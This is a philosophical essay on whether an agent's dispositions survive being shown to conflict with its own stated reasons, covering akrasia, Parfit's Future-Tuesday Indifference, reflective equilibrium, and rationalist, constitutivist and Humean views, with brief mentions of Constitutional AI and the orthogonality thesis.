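# Whether an agent's dispositions persist when shown they conflict with its own stated reasons

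## The question and the ways a conflict can end

Philosophers of action and ethics have long asked what happens, and what ought to happen, when a person learns that one of her dispositions conflicts with reasons she has given. The question covers ordinary weakness of will, such as smoking against one's better judgement, and stranger attitudes that people see no reason to regret. If some dispositions can survive every argument against them, argument alone will not always correct an agent, and some of these agents may not even be making a mistake.

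May and Holton's *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2012) describes a smoker who sincerely admits that it is not best for her to go on smoking, but has no plan to quit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains as most people do, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, even though he knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will be the one to feel it. We can also suppose that he sees nothing wrong with his attitude, which Parfit called Future-Tuesday Indifference.

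Each of them has a disposition, a settled tendency to choose, care or act in a certain way in certain circumstances. She tends to light a cigarette after dinner, and he tends to book the Tuesday operation. An agent's stated reasons are the considerations, rules or judgements it gives as relevant to what to do. The smoker's might include both the risk to her lungs and the pleasure of the cigarette. When she weighs everything she recognises as a reason and concludes that stopping would be best, she has made an all-things-considered judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) distinguishes this from the judgement that an option is better in one respect, using the example of Jimmy, who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal while judging the cereal healthier. Jimmy isn't acting against his overall judgement, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert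 all things considered. The smoker would be like him if she thought the pleasure was worth the risk. She thinks it isn't, and when she freely lights up anyway, philosophers call it akrasia, or weakness of will.

A set of values and beliefs is coherent when it contains no conflict by its own standards. The smoker's judgements may well cohere with one another, but her smoking conflicts with them. The Tuesday man's preferences may fit together at any one moment, but if his indifference lapses at midnight, his earlier and later selves conflict. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) credits this point to the philosopher Sharon Street. Whether he is coherent therefore depends on whether coherence has to hold at a moment or over a life.

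A disposition persists if it still governs an agent's choices after someone has shown the agent the conflict and the agent has understood it. If a smoker nods through a lecture she does not follow and keeps smoking, that does not show that her habit persists in this sense. Announcing a change does not show that a disposition is gone, because the definition depends on what the agent chooses. A woman who declares herself a non-smoker and buys a packet of cigarettes the next morning still has the disposition.

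### Whose standard the disposition breaks

Critics can confuse three different charges. The simplest is that a disposition conflicts with the agent's own verdict. If a smoker has already concluded that she should stop, her critic has no premise to add and can only point out that she still smokes.

In other cases the agent accepts a general rule but has never applied it to the matter at hand. Parfit described a man who gives generously when a fire or flood strikes people within a mile of his home, but will not help people a quarter of a mile further out. The man cares less about suffering beyond the mile; he did not adopt the line as a way of limiting his charity. We can add to Parfit's example that the man also believes a stranger's suffering matters no less for happening further away. He has reached no verdict against his pattern of giving because he has never compared it with this belief,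 so a critic would only need to show him where his giving stops.

If the agent lacks that belief, the critic must supply the standard as well as apply it, and the conflict is with a standard that only the critic holds. The Tuesday man, as he presents himself, is in this position. Parfit objected that the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse of two pains, but the man has never agreed that he needs a reason.

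An agent conflicts with its own reasons only when it breaks its own verdict or a rule it accepts, but a critic who applies his own standard is not necessarily wrong to do so. Parfit thought both the one-mile altruist and the Tuesday man were irrational, meaning open to rational criticism, whether or not they had endorsed a principle against arbitrary lines. The opposing view goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. On Parfit's account of it, reasoning is a matter of truth and falsity, and a desire cannot be false, so a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief. Parfit answered that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a desire may be irrational simply because it gives no reason to act. A follower of Hume would therefore say that the critic and the Tuesday man merely differ, while Parfit would say that the Tuesday man is making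 a mistake.

People sometimes voice standards they don't hold, so real cases need to be sorted with care. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare described an "inverted-commas" use of "ought", in which a smoker who says she ought to stop may mean only that most people, or doctors, would say so. If so, she is breaking their standard rather than her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, people do use "ought" this way, but this probably doesn't explain every apparent case of weakness of will. Regret, or money spent on nicotine patches, would be better evidence that the smoker holds the standard herself.

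### How the conflict can end

The conflict can end in four ways once the agent sees it. The disposition may change, as when the smoker stops smoking or the altruist starts sending money to people farther away.

The agent may instead give up the stated reason. The smoker might reconsider and decide that the pleasure is worth the years it will probably cost her, in which case she keeps smoking and no longer thinks she should stop. The altruist might see how much his rule about strangers demands and conclude that he should never have accepted it. People sometimes drop a reason merely because it has become inconvenient, but sometimes the disposition really was a better guide than the rule, and an observer may be unable to tell which is the case.

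A conflict may also disappear when someone describes the case better. Someone who must undergo one of two painful experiences and prefers the worse one looks irrational, but Parfit listed several reasons he might have. He may want the pain as a penance, want to toughen himself against later pains, hope to strengthen his will by sticking to a hard choice, or believe that great suffering brings wisdom. Parfit also discussed a claim that certain Japanese couples leap from precipices at the height of their ecstasy. On his reading, they want their lives to end at the best point, before the ecstasy fades. This is unusual but not clearly irrational, whereas dying in order to end the ecstasy would make no sense.

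However, with enough ingenuity one can describe almost any choice so that it breaks no rule, and if every such description counted, no agent would ever be in conflict with itself. A fair test is whether the new description fits the agent's other choices. A man who wants the worse pain as a penance should turn down an anaesthetic. If the one-mile altruist says that he was favouring his own community all along, he has to explain why he ignores members of it who live a mile and a half away. Parfit ruled out such a redescription for the Tuesday man by stipulating that he has no further belief that helps to justify his indifference.

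Finally, the agent may leave the conflict unresolved. J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, gave the example of a college dinner where the ice cream is divided into one segment per diner. He takes two, perhaps against his principles. He does not snatch them or lose control of himself, and he need not revise his principles to permit taking the second.

The disposition persists if the agent drops the reason, finds a better description, or lives with the conflict. A smoker who has honestly changed her mind about whether she should quit is no longer inconsistent by her own standards, but one who keeps smoking while still believing she should quit is. Persistence alone is therefore poor evidence that the agent was irrational; one also has to know what happened to the reason.

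### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known method in moral philosophy for dealing with such conflicts gives neither side priority. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed it in the 1950s for logic. People test a rule of inference against the particular inferences they accept, and when the two clash, they may amend the rule or abandon the inference, keeping whichever they are less willing to lose. Rawls (1971) applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* and named it reflective equilibrium, after the state people reach by adjusting general principles and particular judgements to each other until the two agree.

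Rawls wanted principles of justice that people would choose under fair conditions, so he had to say which conditions were fair. He started from weak conditions that most people would grant and asked what principles would follow. He then compared these principles with firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Where they clashed, he could either alter the conditions or withdraw the conviction, and he expected to go back and forth between the two until principles and judgements matched. He treated even the firmest convictions as provisional fixed points. A new case could still upset the match.

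The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls admitted into the process only judgements that people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not upset or frightened, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. The smoker's thought that one more cigarette cannot matter, formed with the packet open in front of her, would probably not qualify. Rawls also preferred a wide form of the method to a narrow one. In the wide form, a person considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields. In the narrow form, she only makes the opinions she began with more consistent.

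An onlooker can't predict from any of this whether a person will give up the principle or the judgement. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described the method as a "level playing field" for the two. The outcome depends on how convincing the person finds each of them after reflection, and people differ in this. Rawls allowed that even one person might be able to reach several equilibria, and that her starting point or the course of her reflection might affect where she ended. There is some evidence that the course of reflection matters more than it should. In a 2015 study cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Whether a person gives up the principle or the judgement may therefore depend partly on which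 of them the critic brought up first.

There is also no agreed formula that would settle the matter. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) observed in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* that philosophers had hardly tried to state the method formally, and offered their own model. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the formal models in this literature have covered only very simple sets of beliefs.

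The outcome of a conflict is easier to predict when one side is fixed. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, discusses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. In Brophy's account, the model revises answers that conflict with the principles, which stay fixed, although it has some latitude in how it applies them. He considers the fixed principles a shortcoming and would let them change too.

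Critics also object to the openness of reflective equilibrium. If the Tuesday man is surer of his indifference than of any principle about equal pains, he can amend the principle to exempt Tuesdays and reach an equilibrium. Critics also cite a person whose considered judgement is that morality requires killing at random. Some defenders reply that anyone with such an immovable commitment may well end up with unreasonable views, just as a scientist who will not give up creationism may do while apparently following scientific procedure. Scanlon adds that one can accept that a person searched conscientiously for an equilibrium without accepting that the resulting principles are justified. This seems right, and it means that a person in equilibrium is no longer in conflict with his own reasons but may still be wrong, as his critic claims.

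To the smoker the method has little to offer. It brings judgements and principles into agreement, and hers agree already.

### Whether it should change and whether it will

The smoker's case shows why two questions need separate answers: whether an agent ought to give up a disposition (the normative question) and whether it will (the predictive question). By her own account she ought to stop smoking, but a sensible friend might still predict that she won't.

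Parfit made a similar distinction in Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995). People mind future pain more than past pain, and the interviewer asked whether this bias was too deep-seated for metaphysical reasoning to remove. Parfit replied that reasoning might change the attitude itself, or only people's belief about whether it is justified. On the more pessimistic view, people are "lumbered" with certain attitudes, and seeing that these are irrational does not remove them. Even then, he thought, the belief could make a practical difference. He was often angry with material objects and sometimes wanted to kick his car, and because this anger was so plainly irrational, he found it easier to think his anger with people was irrational too. He suggested that anger a person does not endorse is likely to be weaker and to pass sooner, which is plausible but based on his own experience alone.

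Parfit also denied that believing in a reason must move a person to act. In an example he took from the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, someone is so depressed that she cares about nothing, yet she believes she has a reason to act because she will later regret not acting. If such a person is possible, a disposition may persist even after conclusive proof that it ought to go.

A disposition can also change when it should have stayed. For example, a generous man may let a clever friend talk him out of his generosity with a bad argument. Experiments in which people revise their choices, or refuse to, are therefore evidence about what agents do, but they do not establish who was right.

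Philosophers also often say that a rational agent *would* give the disposition up. This is a claim about rational agents, not a command or a forecast. It supports a prediction about the smoker only if she is rational in the relevant respect, and her smoking puts that in doubt.

There are four main positions on whether a disposition can survive being shown to conflict with the agent's own stated reasons. They are not all rivals, because they bear differently on what an agent ought to do and what it will do. On the first, a rational agent who understood the conflict would give up the disposition, so its survival is a sign of some failure of rationality. On the second, which is Humean, a disposition that coheres with the rest of the agent's values and beliefs can survive every argument, because no argument against it starts from premises the agent must accept. On the third, held by philosophers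 who take akrasia at face value, an agent can see the conflict, stand by its judgment and still act on the disposition. On the fourth, the outcome depends on the agent's capacity to recognise reasons (receptivity) and its capacity to choose and act on the ones it recognises (reactivity).

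## The view that a rational agent would give the disposition up

Rationalists about practical reason claim that when someone understands a good reason against one of her dispositions and keeps the disposition anyway, the fault lies in her, and the reason is as good as it was before. Socrates went further and denied that anyone knowingly acts against her own judgement, but a modern rationalist can allow that a smoker may judge that she should stop and still smoke. He says only that she is failing at something, and that she would stop if she were not.

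### When a reason leaves someone cold

Christine Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) answers a doubt that goes back to Hume, who thought that reasoning can move a person to act only by drawing on a passion or desire she already has. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, explains that Korsgaard distinguished two doubts. Content scepticism doubts that reason can tell us what to pursue, as opposed to how to get it, and motivational scepticism doubts that reason could move us even if it did. She argued that motivational scepticism has no force of its own because it always depends on content scepticism.

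Korsgaard began by granting Hume the premise that a consideration that could never move anyone to act is not a reason for acting, a view philosophers call internalism. The opposing view, externalism, allows that someone could fully understand why they ought to do something and still have no motivation to do it. Korsgaard objected that such a reason could neither prompt an action nor explain one.

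She then argued that Hume's followers had misread the premise. It requires reasons to be "capable of motivating rational persons", and people are not always rational. Suppose a man wants to be rid of a toothache and knows that a dentist can see him this afternoon, but he stays home because the drill terrifies him. We would say that fear stopped him, not that the toothache gave him no reason to go. Hume could fault such a man only for a false belief, and this man has none, so a Humean must say that he wants to avoid the drill more than he wants to lose the pain. Korsgaard thought that this description is sometimes wrong. A person can want an end, see an easy and sufficient means to it, and simply fail to take the means, which she called "true irrationality". We can even imagine a creature that reasons perfectly well about causes and effects, and so knows how to reach its goals, but never acts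 on this knowledge.

If that is possible, then even the means-end reasons that Humeans accept motivate an agent only if she is responsive to them, and rage, grief or illness can stop her from responding. So an argument's failure to move someone does not show that it gave her no reason. A sceptic who wants to conclude that it gave her none has to show independently that there are no reasons of that kind, which is content scepticism again.

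The argument is good, but it shows only that there can be a reason to give up a disposition that has survived argument. It does not supply that reason. The smoker has given one herself, but the one-mile altruist and the Tuesday man may not have, so a rationalist who wants to criticise them still has to say where the reason comes from.

### Smith on coherence and convergence

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith's early paper *Reason and Desire* describes a Humean strategy of listing every way to criticise a person's desires through mistakes in their beliefs, in the hope that there are no other ways to criticise them. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that there are, and looked for them in the way people deliberate. On his account, a person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it in those circumstances.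 To be fully rational, she must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly.

Smith holds that correct deliberation includes looking for a justification of one's desires as a whole. A person starts with many particular desires and asks whether some more general desire would explain and support them. She has a reason to acquire the general desire if it would make the set more coherent and unified, and a particular desire that fits badly with the rest becomes a candidate for removal. This process closely resembles Rawls's reflective equilibrium, with desires in place of moral judgements. Smith's account departs from Hume's because it allows a person to gain or lose a basic desire in this way without changing her mind about any matter of fact.

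The altruist wants to help a family whose house burned down half a mile away and the people on a flooded street just under a mile away. A general desire that people in distress get help would support both desires, but it would also support helping a family a mile and a quarter away. He can exclude that family only by limiting the general desire to people within a mile, and that limit does nothing to support his other desires. Arbitrary exceptions like this make a set of desires less unified without any compensating benefit, so an agent who deliberates has some reason to give them up.

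Coherence does not determine what he should change, however, because he could also become coherent by ceasing to care about anyone's distress. That would be the more disruptive change if his generosity is strong and connected with much else in his life, but this depends on his character, and a colder man might find it easy.

Smith therefore also claimed that fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He argued that people who dispute what there is reason to do assume they are discussing the same thing, which they would not be if each person's reasons depended on the desires he started with. He accepted that if rational agents would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind we talk about. He was optimistic about convergence because argument had helped produce agreement in past moral disputes, such as those over slavery and women's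 rights. He also discussed a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to gain wealth however much it harms other people. In Smith's view, this man holds an opinion about what any rational creature would want, and he shows a kind of intellectual arrogance in trusting it over the contrary opinion of nearly everyone else.

The historical evidence is weaker than Smith needs. Wars, laws and economic change also helped to end slavery, and agreement among real people, who are never fully informed, is only weak evidence of what fully rational people would want. A criminal who says "I do not care what rational creatures would want" is not making the mistake Smith attributes to him.

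A more modest argument in the same book bears more directly on stated reasons. On Smith's analysis, if the smoker judges that she has reason to stop, she believes that she would want herself to stop if she were fully rational. If she has no desire to stop, her belief and her desires fit together badly by her own standards, and acquiring the desire would improve the fit. An agent who tends towards coherence will therefore tend to want what she judges she has reason to do. This argument does not require convergence with anyone else, but the smoker could want to stop and still not do so.

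### Parfit on the nature of pain

Parfit argues in *On What Matters* (2011) that facts about the things we might want or do give us reasons, and that our desires do not, even when deliberation has improved them.

Esterhazy (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, counts Parfit among the defenders of a related view, normative realism, on which reasons are normally facts, not states of mind. When Jim puts on a raincoat, his reason is that it is raining, not that he believes it is. Joseph Raz supported this view by arguing that facts, not people's beliefs about them, should guide what people do, and that a reason can exist without a person being aware of it. A Humean could agree and still say that the rain is a reason for Jim because he wants to stay dry. Parfit rejected this dependence on desire, holding that some facts count in favour of an action whatever the agent wants.

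Parfit's main argument concerns a man who knows exactly what a future period of agony would be like and has deliberated as well as anyone could. He has no present desire to avoid the agony, and it would frustrate none of his other present desires. If all reasons come from present desires, he has no reason to avoid it, even if he could do so by moving his hand. Parfit thought this plainly false and concluded that any theory that implies it is false too.

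An obvious reply is that agony would not be agony unless the person hated it, so a desire is involved. Parfit agreed that pain is bad because we dislike the sensation while we have it, and he held that this dislike is neither rational nor irrational. But he distinguished it from a present desire about whether to have the sensation later, which can respond to reasons, including what the pain will be like. Someone who defends a theory based on present desires can appeal to the later dislike only by adding that a person has reason to care about it now, whether or not he does, and that would concede Parfit's point.

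The whole argument depends on the premise that everyone has a reason to avoid agony. A determined Humean can reject this premise, and Parfit has no deeper one from which to derive it, though most people will find it hard to reject. Even if they accept it, it shows only what the man ought to want. Parfit did not think that people who believe they have a reason must be motivated by it, so for him "a rational agent would avoid the agony" describes someone who responds to reasons as he should.

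Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, objected to this kind of view, which she called substantive realism. Weighing reasons is easy when one painkiller must go either to a patient recovering from surgery or to someone with a stubbed toe. But she saw no general ground for expecting reasons to add up to a verdict in harder cases if they are separate facts. She also found it suspiciously lucky that creatures who cannot act without reasons should happen to find them in the world. On her own view, which she takes from Kant, reasons get their authority from laws that agents give themselves. An agent who reflects badly can still be wrong, but even then there is a sense in which he ought to do what he tells himself to do.

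Korsgaard and Parfit therefore disagree about how much a person's stated reasons matter when those reasons are mistaken. Suppose a friend convinces a generous man that generosity is a vice. On Parfit's view, the friend's bad argument gives the man no reason to become less generous. Korsgaard would agree that the man has reasoned badly, but on her view he now in some sense fails himself each time he gives money away.

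Korsgaard also addressed a gap in the rationalist case. The British philosopher John Broome has argued that rationality only forbids certain combinations of attitudes. It forbids the smoker to judge that she must stop while not intending to stop, and she can comply by intending to stop or by dropping the judgement. If so, a rational agent need not give up the disposition. Korsgaard replied that rational requirements govern thinking, and thinking has a direction. She imagined a chef who writes recipes in Broome's style. Instead of telling the cook to add salt once the tomatoes and mushrooms have cooked, he writes only that the cook should either add salt or have put in black olives by mistake, so the cook never learns what to do next. Korsgaard's reply seems right about someone who is following her own reasoning through to action. The smoker may still reconsider whether to quit if she learns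 something new about smoking, but the discomfort of disagreeing with herself is not evidence about whether smoking is worth it.

### Norms that come with acting

Someone could still ask why she should follow reason at all. Korsgaard, in her later work, and the American philosopher David Velleman try to answer by showing that anyone who acts is already bound by certain norms. Philosophers call this approach constitutivism because it draws the norms from what makes something an action.

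Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, explains Korsgaard's version with her example of a house. A house should have a roof so that it can shelter people, but anyone who asks why it should shelter people does not understand what a house is. Korsgaard held that, in the same way, action is the activity by which a person makes herself into a unified agent. Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts this with a picture she found in Hume, where reason and passion fight for control of a person. She thought her own model, in which reason and passion have different jobs within one constitution, could explain how an action differs from an event and what lets us attribute it to someone. As Garnett puts it in a review of her book *Self-Constitution*, anyone who tries to act is thereby trying to conform to the principles of practical reason, and we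 have no choice but to act.

Velleman holds that acting involves aiming at self-understanding, so an agent wants, among other things, to do what makes sense to her. If a smoker judges that she shouldn't smoke, her smoking presumably makes less sense to her than it would if she approved of it, which already gives her some motive to end the conflict. But she could also satisfy her desire for self-understanding by coming to see herself as the sort of person who smokes and regrets it.

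David Enoch raised the best-known objection to constitutivism in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). If we tell someone that she must care about the norms of action to count as an agent, she can reply that she is content to be a "shmagent", a being that lacks whatever is essential to agency but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible. Similarly, telling a man who only enjoys the look of a chessboard that his move is not chess will not make him take it back. We could offer her a reason to be an agent, but then the authority of the norms would rest on that reason, which constitutivism would not have explained.

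Enoch reviewed the replies in "Shmagency Revisited", a chapter of Brady (2011), *New Waves in Metaethics*. Velleman replied that the objector already has the aim she questions, since asking for a reason shows that she wants to do what makes sense. He added that she cannot opt out of agency, because sleep is only a pause and suicide would itself be an action. Luca Ferrero similarly argued that there is no standpoint outside agency from which a shmagent could issue the challenge.

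Enoch answered that caring about something, even inescapably, does not show that one should. He himself rejects patriotism on moral grounds, yet the national anthem moves him, and he has tried without success to stop caring how his country's tennis team does. He also doubted that agents must care about the aim. A father who lets his daughter win at chess does not care about winning, but he is surely playing chess. As for the missing standpoint, Enoch held that nobody needs to occupy one. He imagined a philosopher who believes that journal papers corrupt philosophy and says so in a journal paper. She is being inconsistent, but that doesn't show she is wrong about journal papers.

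I think Enoch has the stronger argument if constitutivists want to justify the norms. Their claim about motives could still matter for prediction. If every agent wants to make sense to herself, showing her a conflict in her own reasons will engage something she cares about. But Velleman's argument doesn't show how strong that motive is compared with the wish for a cigarette.

Korsgaard's version also seems to make bad actions impossible, because it defines both action and good action as what unifies the agent. She answers that action comes in degrees and a bad action is less of an action. Silverstein objects that the worse someone behaves, the less the standard then applies to what she does. We can declare such a person not one of us, but the philosopher Peter Railton called that "xenophobia, not criticism". The objection is awkward for Korsgaard, who had charged Hume with leaving no room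 for true irrationality. *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the charge against Humeans with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who is never disobeyed because he commands only what his subjects will do anyway.

One way to repair constitutivism is to separate what a thing does from what it is for. A house built for shelter can leak and still be a house, and an action can fail to achieve its aim and still be an action. But Silverstein argues that constitutivists must still explain why failing to achieve the aim amounts to going against a reason. He thinks they need a separate account of what reasons are.

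### Whether the claim predicts anything

Rationalists hold that a rational agent would give up a disposition once shown that it conflicts with her own stated reasons. A smoker shown such a conflict would count as rational if she quit and irrational if she didn't. Because the claim is consistent with either outcome, it may only describe how rationalists use the word "rational".

Russell makes a version of this charge against Korsgaard. She can explain why reasons sometimes fail to move people, by citing grief or rage, but she does not explain how reasons move people when they succeed. She thought this required no special mechanism, just as none is needed to explain why a rational person believes the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell replies that a belief does not have to move anyone's limbs, whereas a reason for action has to bring about a change in the world. He compares her to someone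 who says that there are flames without heat and that they ignite flammable things. Asked how, this person answers that they must, because otherwise the things would not be flammable. Russell thinks this assumes what the sceptic doubts. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) acknowledges that her earlier paper may have given the impression of settling the matter by stipulation, and Russell thinks that impression was accurate.

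I think the best answer is to judge whether someone is rational without looking at the disposition in dispute. The man with the toothache pays his bills on time, takes an umbrella when he expects rain and has his eyes tested when his sight gets worse, so he plainly acts on his own reasons most of the time. The rationalist can therefore predict that he will go to the dentist, and that if he doesn't, something identifiable has stopped him. It may well be fear of the drill, which we can test by offering him a sedative. If he takes it, feels calm, still judges that he should go and still stays at home, the rationalist should admit that the prediction has failed rather than invent a hidden obstacle.

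Even if we define "flammable", Russell's own example, in terms of burning, we can still learn from some logs that dry pine burns and predict that the next one will. If it does not, we can check whether it is damp. People made such predictions long before anyone understood combustion, so the lack of a mechanism does not make the rationalist's forecast empty. Russell's question of how reason alone could move anyone remains open. A Humean will say that the man went to the dentist because he wanted to be rid of the pain, and the test does not rule this out.

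People may also be rational in some areas but not others. Someone who acts on her judgement about money and exercise may never do so about cigarettes. If we then say that she is not rational *about cigarettes*, and our only evidence is that she smokes, our reasoning is circular again. The forecast is useful only to the extent that acting on one's judgement in one area predicts doing so in another, and philosophers cannot establish that by argument.

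A rationalist can also offer her view as a standard of rationality without predicting what anyone will do. The standard still holds when people fall short of it, just as a rule of inference holds when students break it. But she then has to show that people ought to meet the standard, which means relying again on Smith's convergence or Parfit's claim about agony. This is fairly easy for the smoker, because the standard is the smoker's own verdict. It is harder for the altruist and the Tuesday man, because they have never accepted the principle in question, and we can infer little about how they would respond to it from their record of acting on their own judgements.

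## The view that a coherent disposition can survive every argument

Humeans think that the Tuesday man need not accept that pain matters equally on every day of the week. If his indifference fits with the rest of his outlook, he can understand every argument against it and remain indifferent without making a mistake.

### Hume on passion and reason

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects, and that neither result moves a person who is indifferent to it. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay the right sum, and the total would not move him if he did not care about his debts. Hume inferred that reason cannot hold a passion back either, because only a contrary impulse can do that. If reason could supply such an impulse, it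 could also start an action by itself, which he had just denied.

Hume's other argument is that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent anything, so they cannot be false. Being angry, he thought, is simply a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. We may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads us to choose means that will not work, but the mistake is strictly in the judgement. So Hume held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger is not going against reason. The comparison with height is hard to accept, since people are usually angry with someone about something. Later Humeans tend to say instead that a desire can be about the world without being mistaken when the world fails to match it.

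Hume also predicted that passions always give way once we see that they rest on a false supposition. If I want a fruit because I expect it to taste delicious, my longing will end when you convince me that it does not. This prediction is too optimistic. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume describes a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who trembles although he knows that he cannot fall.

Hume thought that when people resist a temptation, one passion has overcome another, though they often feel that reason has won. Some desires, such as the love of life, cause so little disturbance that we mistake them for reason. The smoker's wish for a long life may be one of these calm passions, and whether it prevails over her craving depends on her temperament. Hume could therefore accept that people knowingly act against their interests. He even held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer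 what one admits is the lesser good. On his account, then, coherence makes no difference, and the smoker's habit is no more open to rational criticism than the Tuesday man's indifference. Modern Humeans who want to say that the smoker is going wrong by her own standards have to add something to Hume's account.

### Williams on internal reasons

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the British philosopher Bernard Williams began with a simple model on which a person has a reason to do something if it would serve one of her desires. He called the model "sub-Humean", since Hume's own views were more complex, and set out to improve it. He kept the idea that reasons depend on a person's "subjective motivational set", which includes her desires but also her loyalties, projects, emotional responses and habits of evaluation. On his account, she has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation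 could lead her to it from this set.

Sound deliberation corrects false beliefs. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he takes for gin. He mistakenly thinks he has a reason to drink the mixture. Deliberation can also clarify or change what a person wants. Someone who wants an entertaining evening must work out what would count as one, and someone who vividly imagines an outcome may start or stop wanting it. So people can be wrong about their own reasons, and an argument can correct them. The one-mile altruist can probably reason his way to helping a family just beyond the one-mile limit if he cares about people in distress as such, but he may not be able to if he cares only about people within it.

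Williams's condition does not by itself show that a disposition can survive every argument. Korsgaard granted Hume a similar condition, and Williams later accepted that his own leaves room for principles that would move anyone who deliberated well. To reach that conclusion, a Humean also has to deny that such principles exist. Philosophers still disagree about how Williams meant to support his condition. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* finds weaknesses in four versions of the argument usually attributed to him and proposes a different reading.

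### Minds that an argument does not move

Someone who accepts the premises of an argument still has to draw the conclusion. Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) illustrates this. Achilles argues that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to each other because they are equal to the same thing, and things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but asks why he should accept the conclusion. Achilles gets him to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and writes this down as a third premise. The Tortoise still does not draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs a fourth premise linking the first three to the conclusion, and then a fifth.

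The Tortoise lacks the disposition to draw the inference, and no further premise can supply it. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) applies this lesson to action. If a woman intends to get to Amarillo and believes that she has to go north to get there, her attitudes already support going north. She does not first have to accept a principle requiring her to take the means to her ends. If she did, she would presumably need another requiring her to follow that one.

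The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about possible minds in general in his essay "No Universally Compelling Arguments" (2008). A mind's response to an argument is a physical event, so for any mind that agrees, someone could in principle build another that disagrees. A specification a trillion bits long can be filled in two to the power of a trillion ways, so a claim about how every mind of that size responds has a vast number of chances to be false. Yudkowsky suspected that people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost inside each mind that any valid argument would convince. A related claim, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that great intelligence can go with almost any goal.

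This view answers the predictive question well but leaves the normative one open. Some possible mind would reject a proof in arithmetic, but nobody concludes from this that the proof is faulty. Likewise, any bad argument would persuade some possible mind. Unlike the Tuesday man, the Tortoise has granted premises that commit him to the conclusion, so a critic can fault him for not drawing it. To show that the Tuesday man is making no mistake, a Humean needs an account of what reasons are, not just the observation that no argument will change the man's mind.

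### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street offers such an account, which she calls Humean constructivism. She holds that things are valuable "ultimately because we value them" (quoted in Greif, 2025, *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*), and that agents do not discover values that already existed. Greif describes her example of two simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Neither value is correct or incorrect, because neither organism has another value to test it against. But if both come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to leave it alone and the second has a reason to eat it, even if they don't know it is poisonous.

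An agent with many values can test each against the rest. According to Street, a judgement about what one has reason to do is true if one's other judgements, together with the ordinary facts, entail it. In one of her examples, Ann cares above all about counting blades of grass but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Ann is wrong, because a calculator would help her count. Schwartz and Velasco recount Street's comparison with baseball, where a runner is safe if the rules and the events on the field entail that he is. An ideal umpire would also call him safe, but the call is not what makes him safe.

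Street explains where the rules of entailment come from by saying that certain connections are part of what it is to judge. If she said instead that agents ought to be consistent, she would be relying on a standard that no agent had constructed. Greif gives the example of Joe, who says that he absolutely must be home before midnight but also says, fully aware of what he is saying, that he has no reason to catch the last train that would get him there. On Street's view, Joe isn't making a normative judgement at all, just as a person without children isn't a parent. This resembles Korsgaard's appeal to norms that come with acting. But Korsgaard hoped to derive morality from what all agents have in common, while Street thinks that people with very different values would have very different reasons.

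Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, argues that the practice of a community of people who reason together fixes the commitments that a judgement carries. If the agent's own opinion fixed them, she could never be wrong about what followed from her judgement. This helps a critic somewhat, because a man who says that he values his health cannot simply decide that his lungs have nothing to do with it. But it does not give the critic a premise to use against someone who does not value his health.

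### The ideally coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard devised a case in 1999 to test Korsgaard's theory, and critics have since used it against Street's. He imagined a Caligula who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula makes no factual errors. He understands what torture does to his victims and chooses it for that reason, and none of his other values conflict with it.

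Korsgaard argued that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own capacity to choose her ends, and that consistency then requires her to value the same capacity in other people. Caligula can accept the first step and reject the second, because he values his own capacity to choose but has never held that this capacity matters regardless of who has it. He already knows that his victims have it too.

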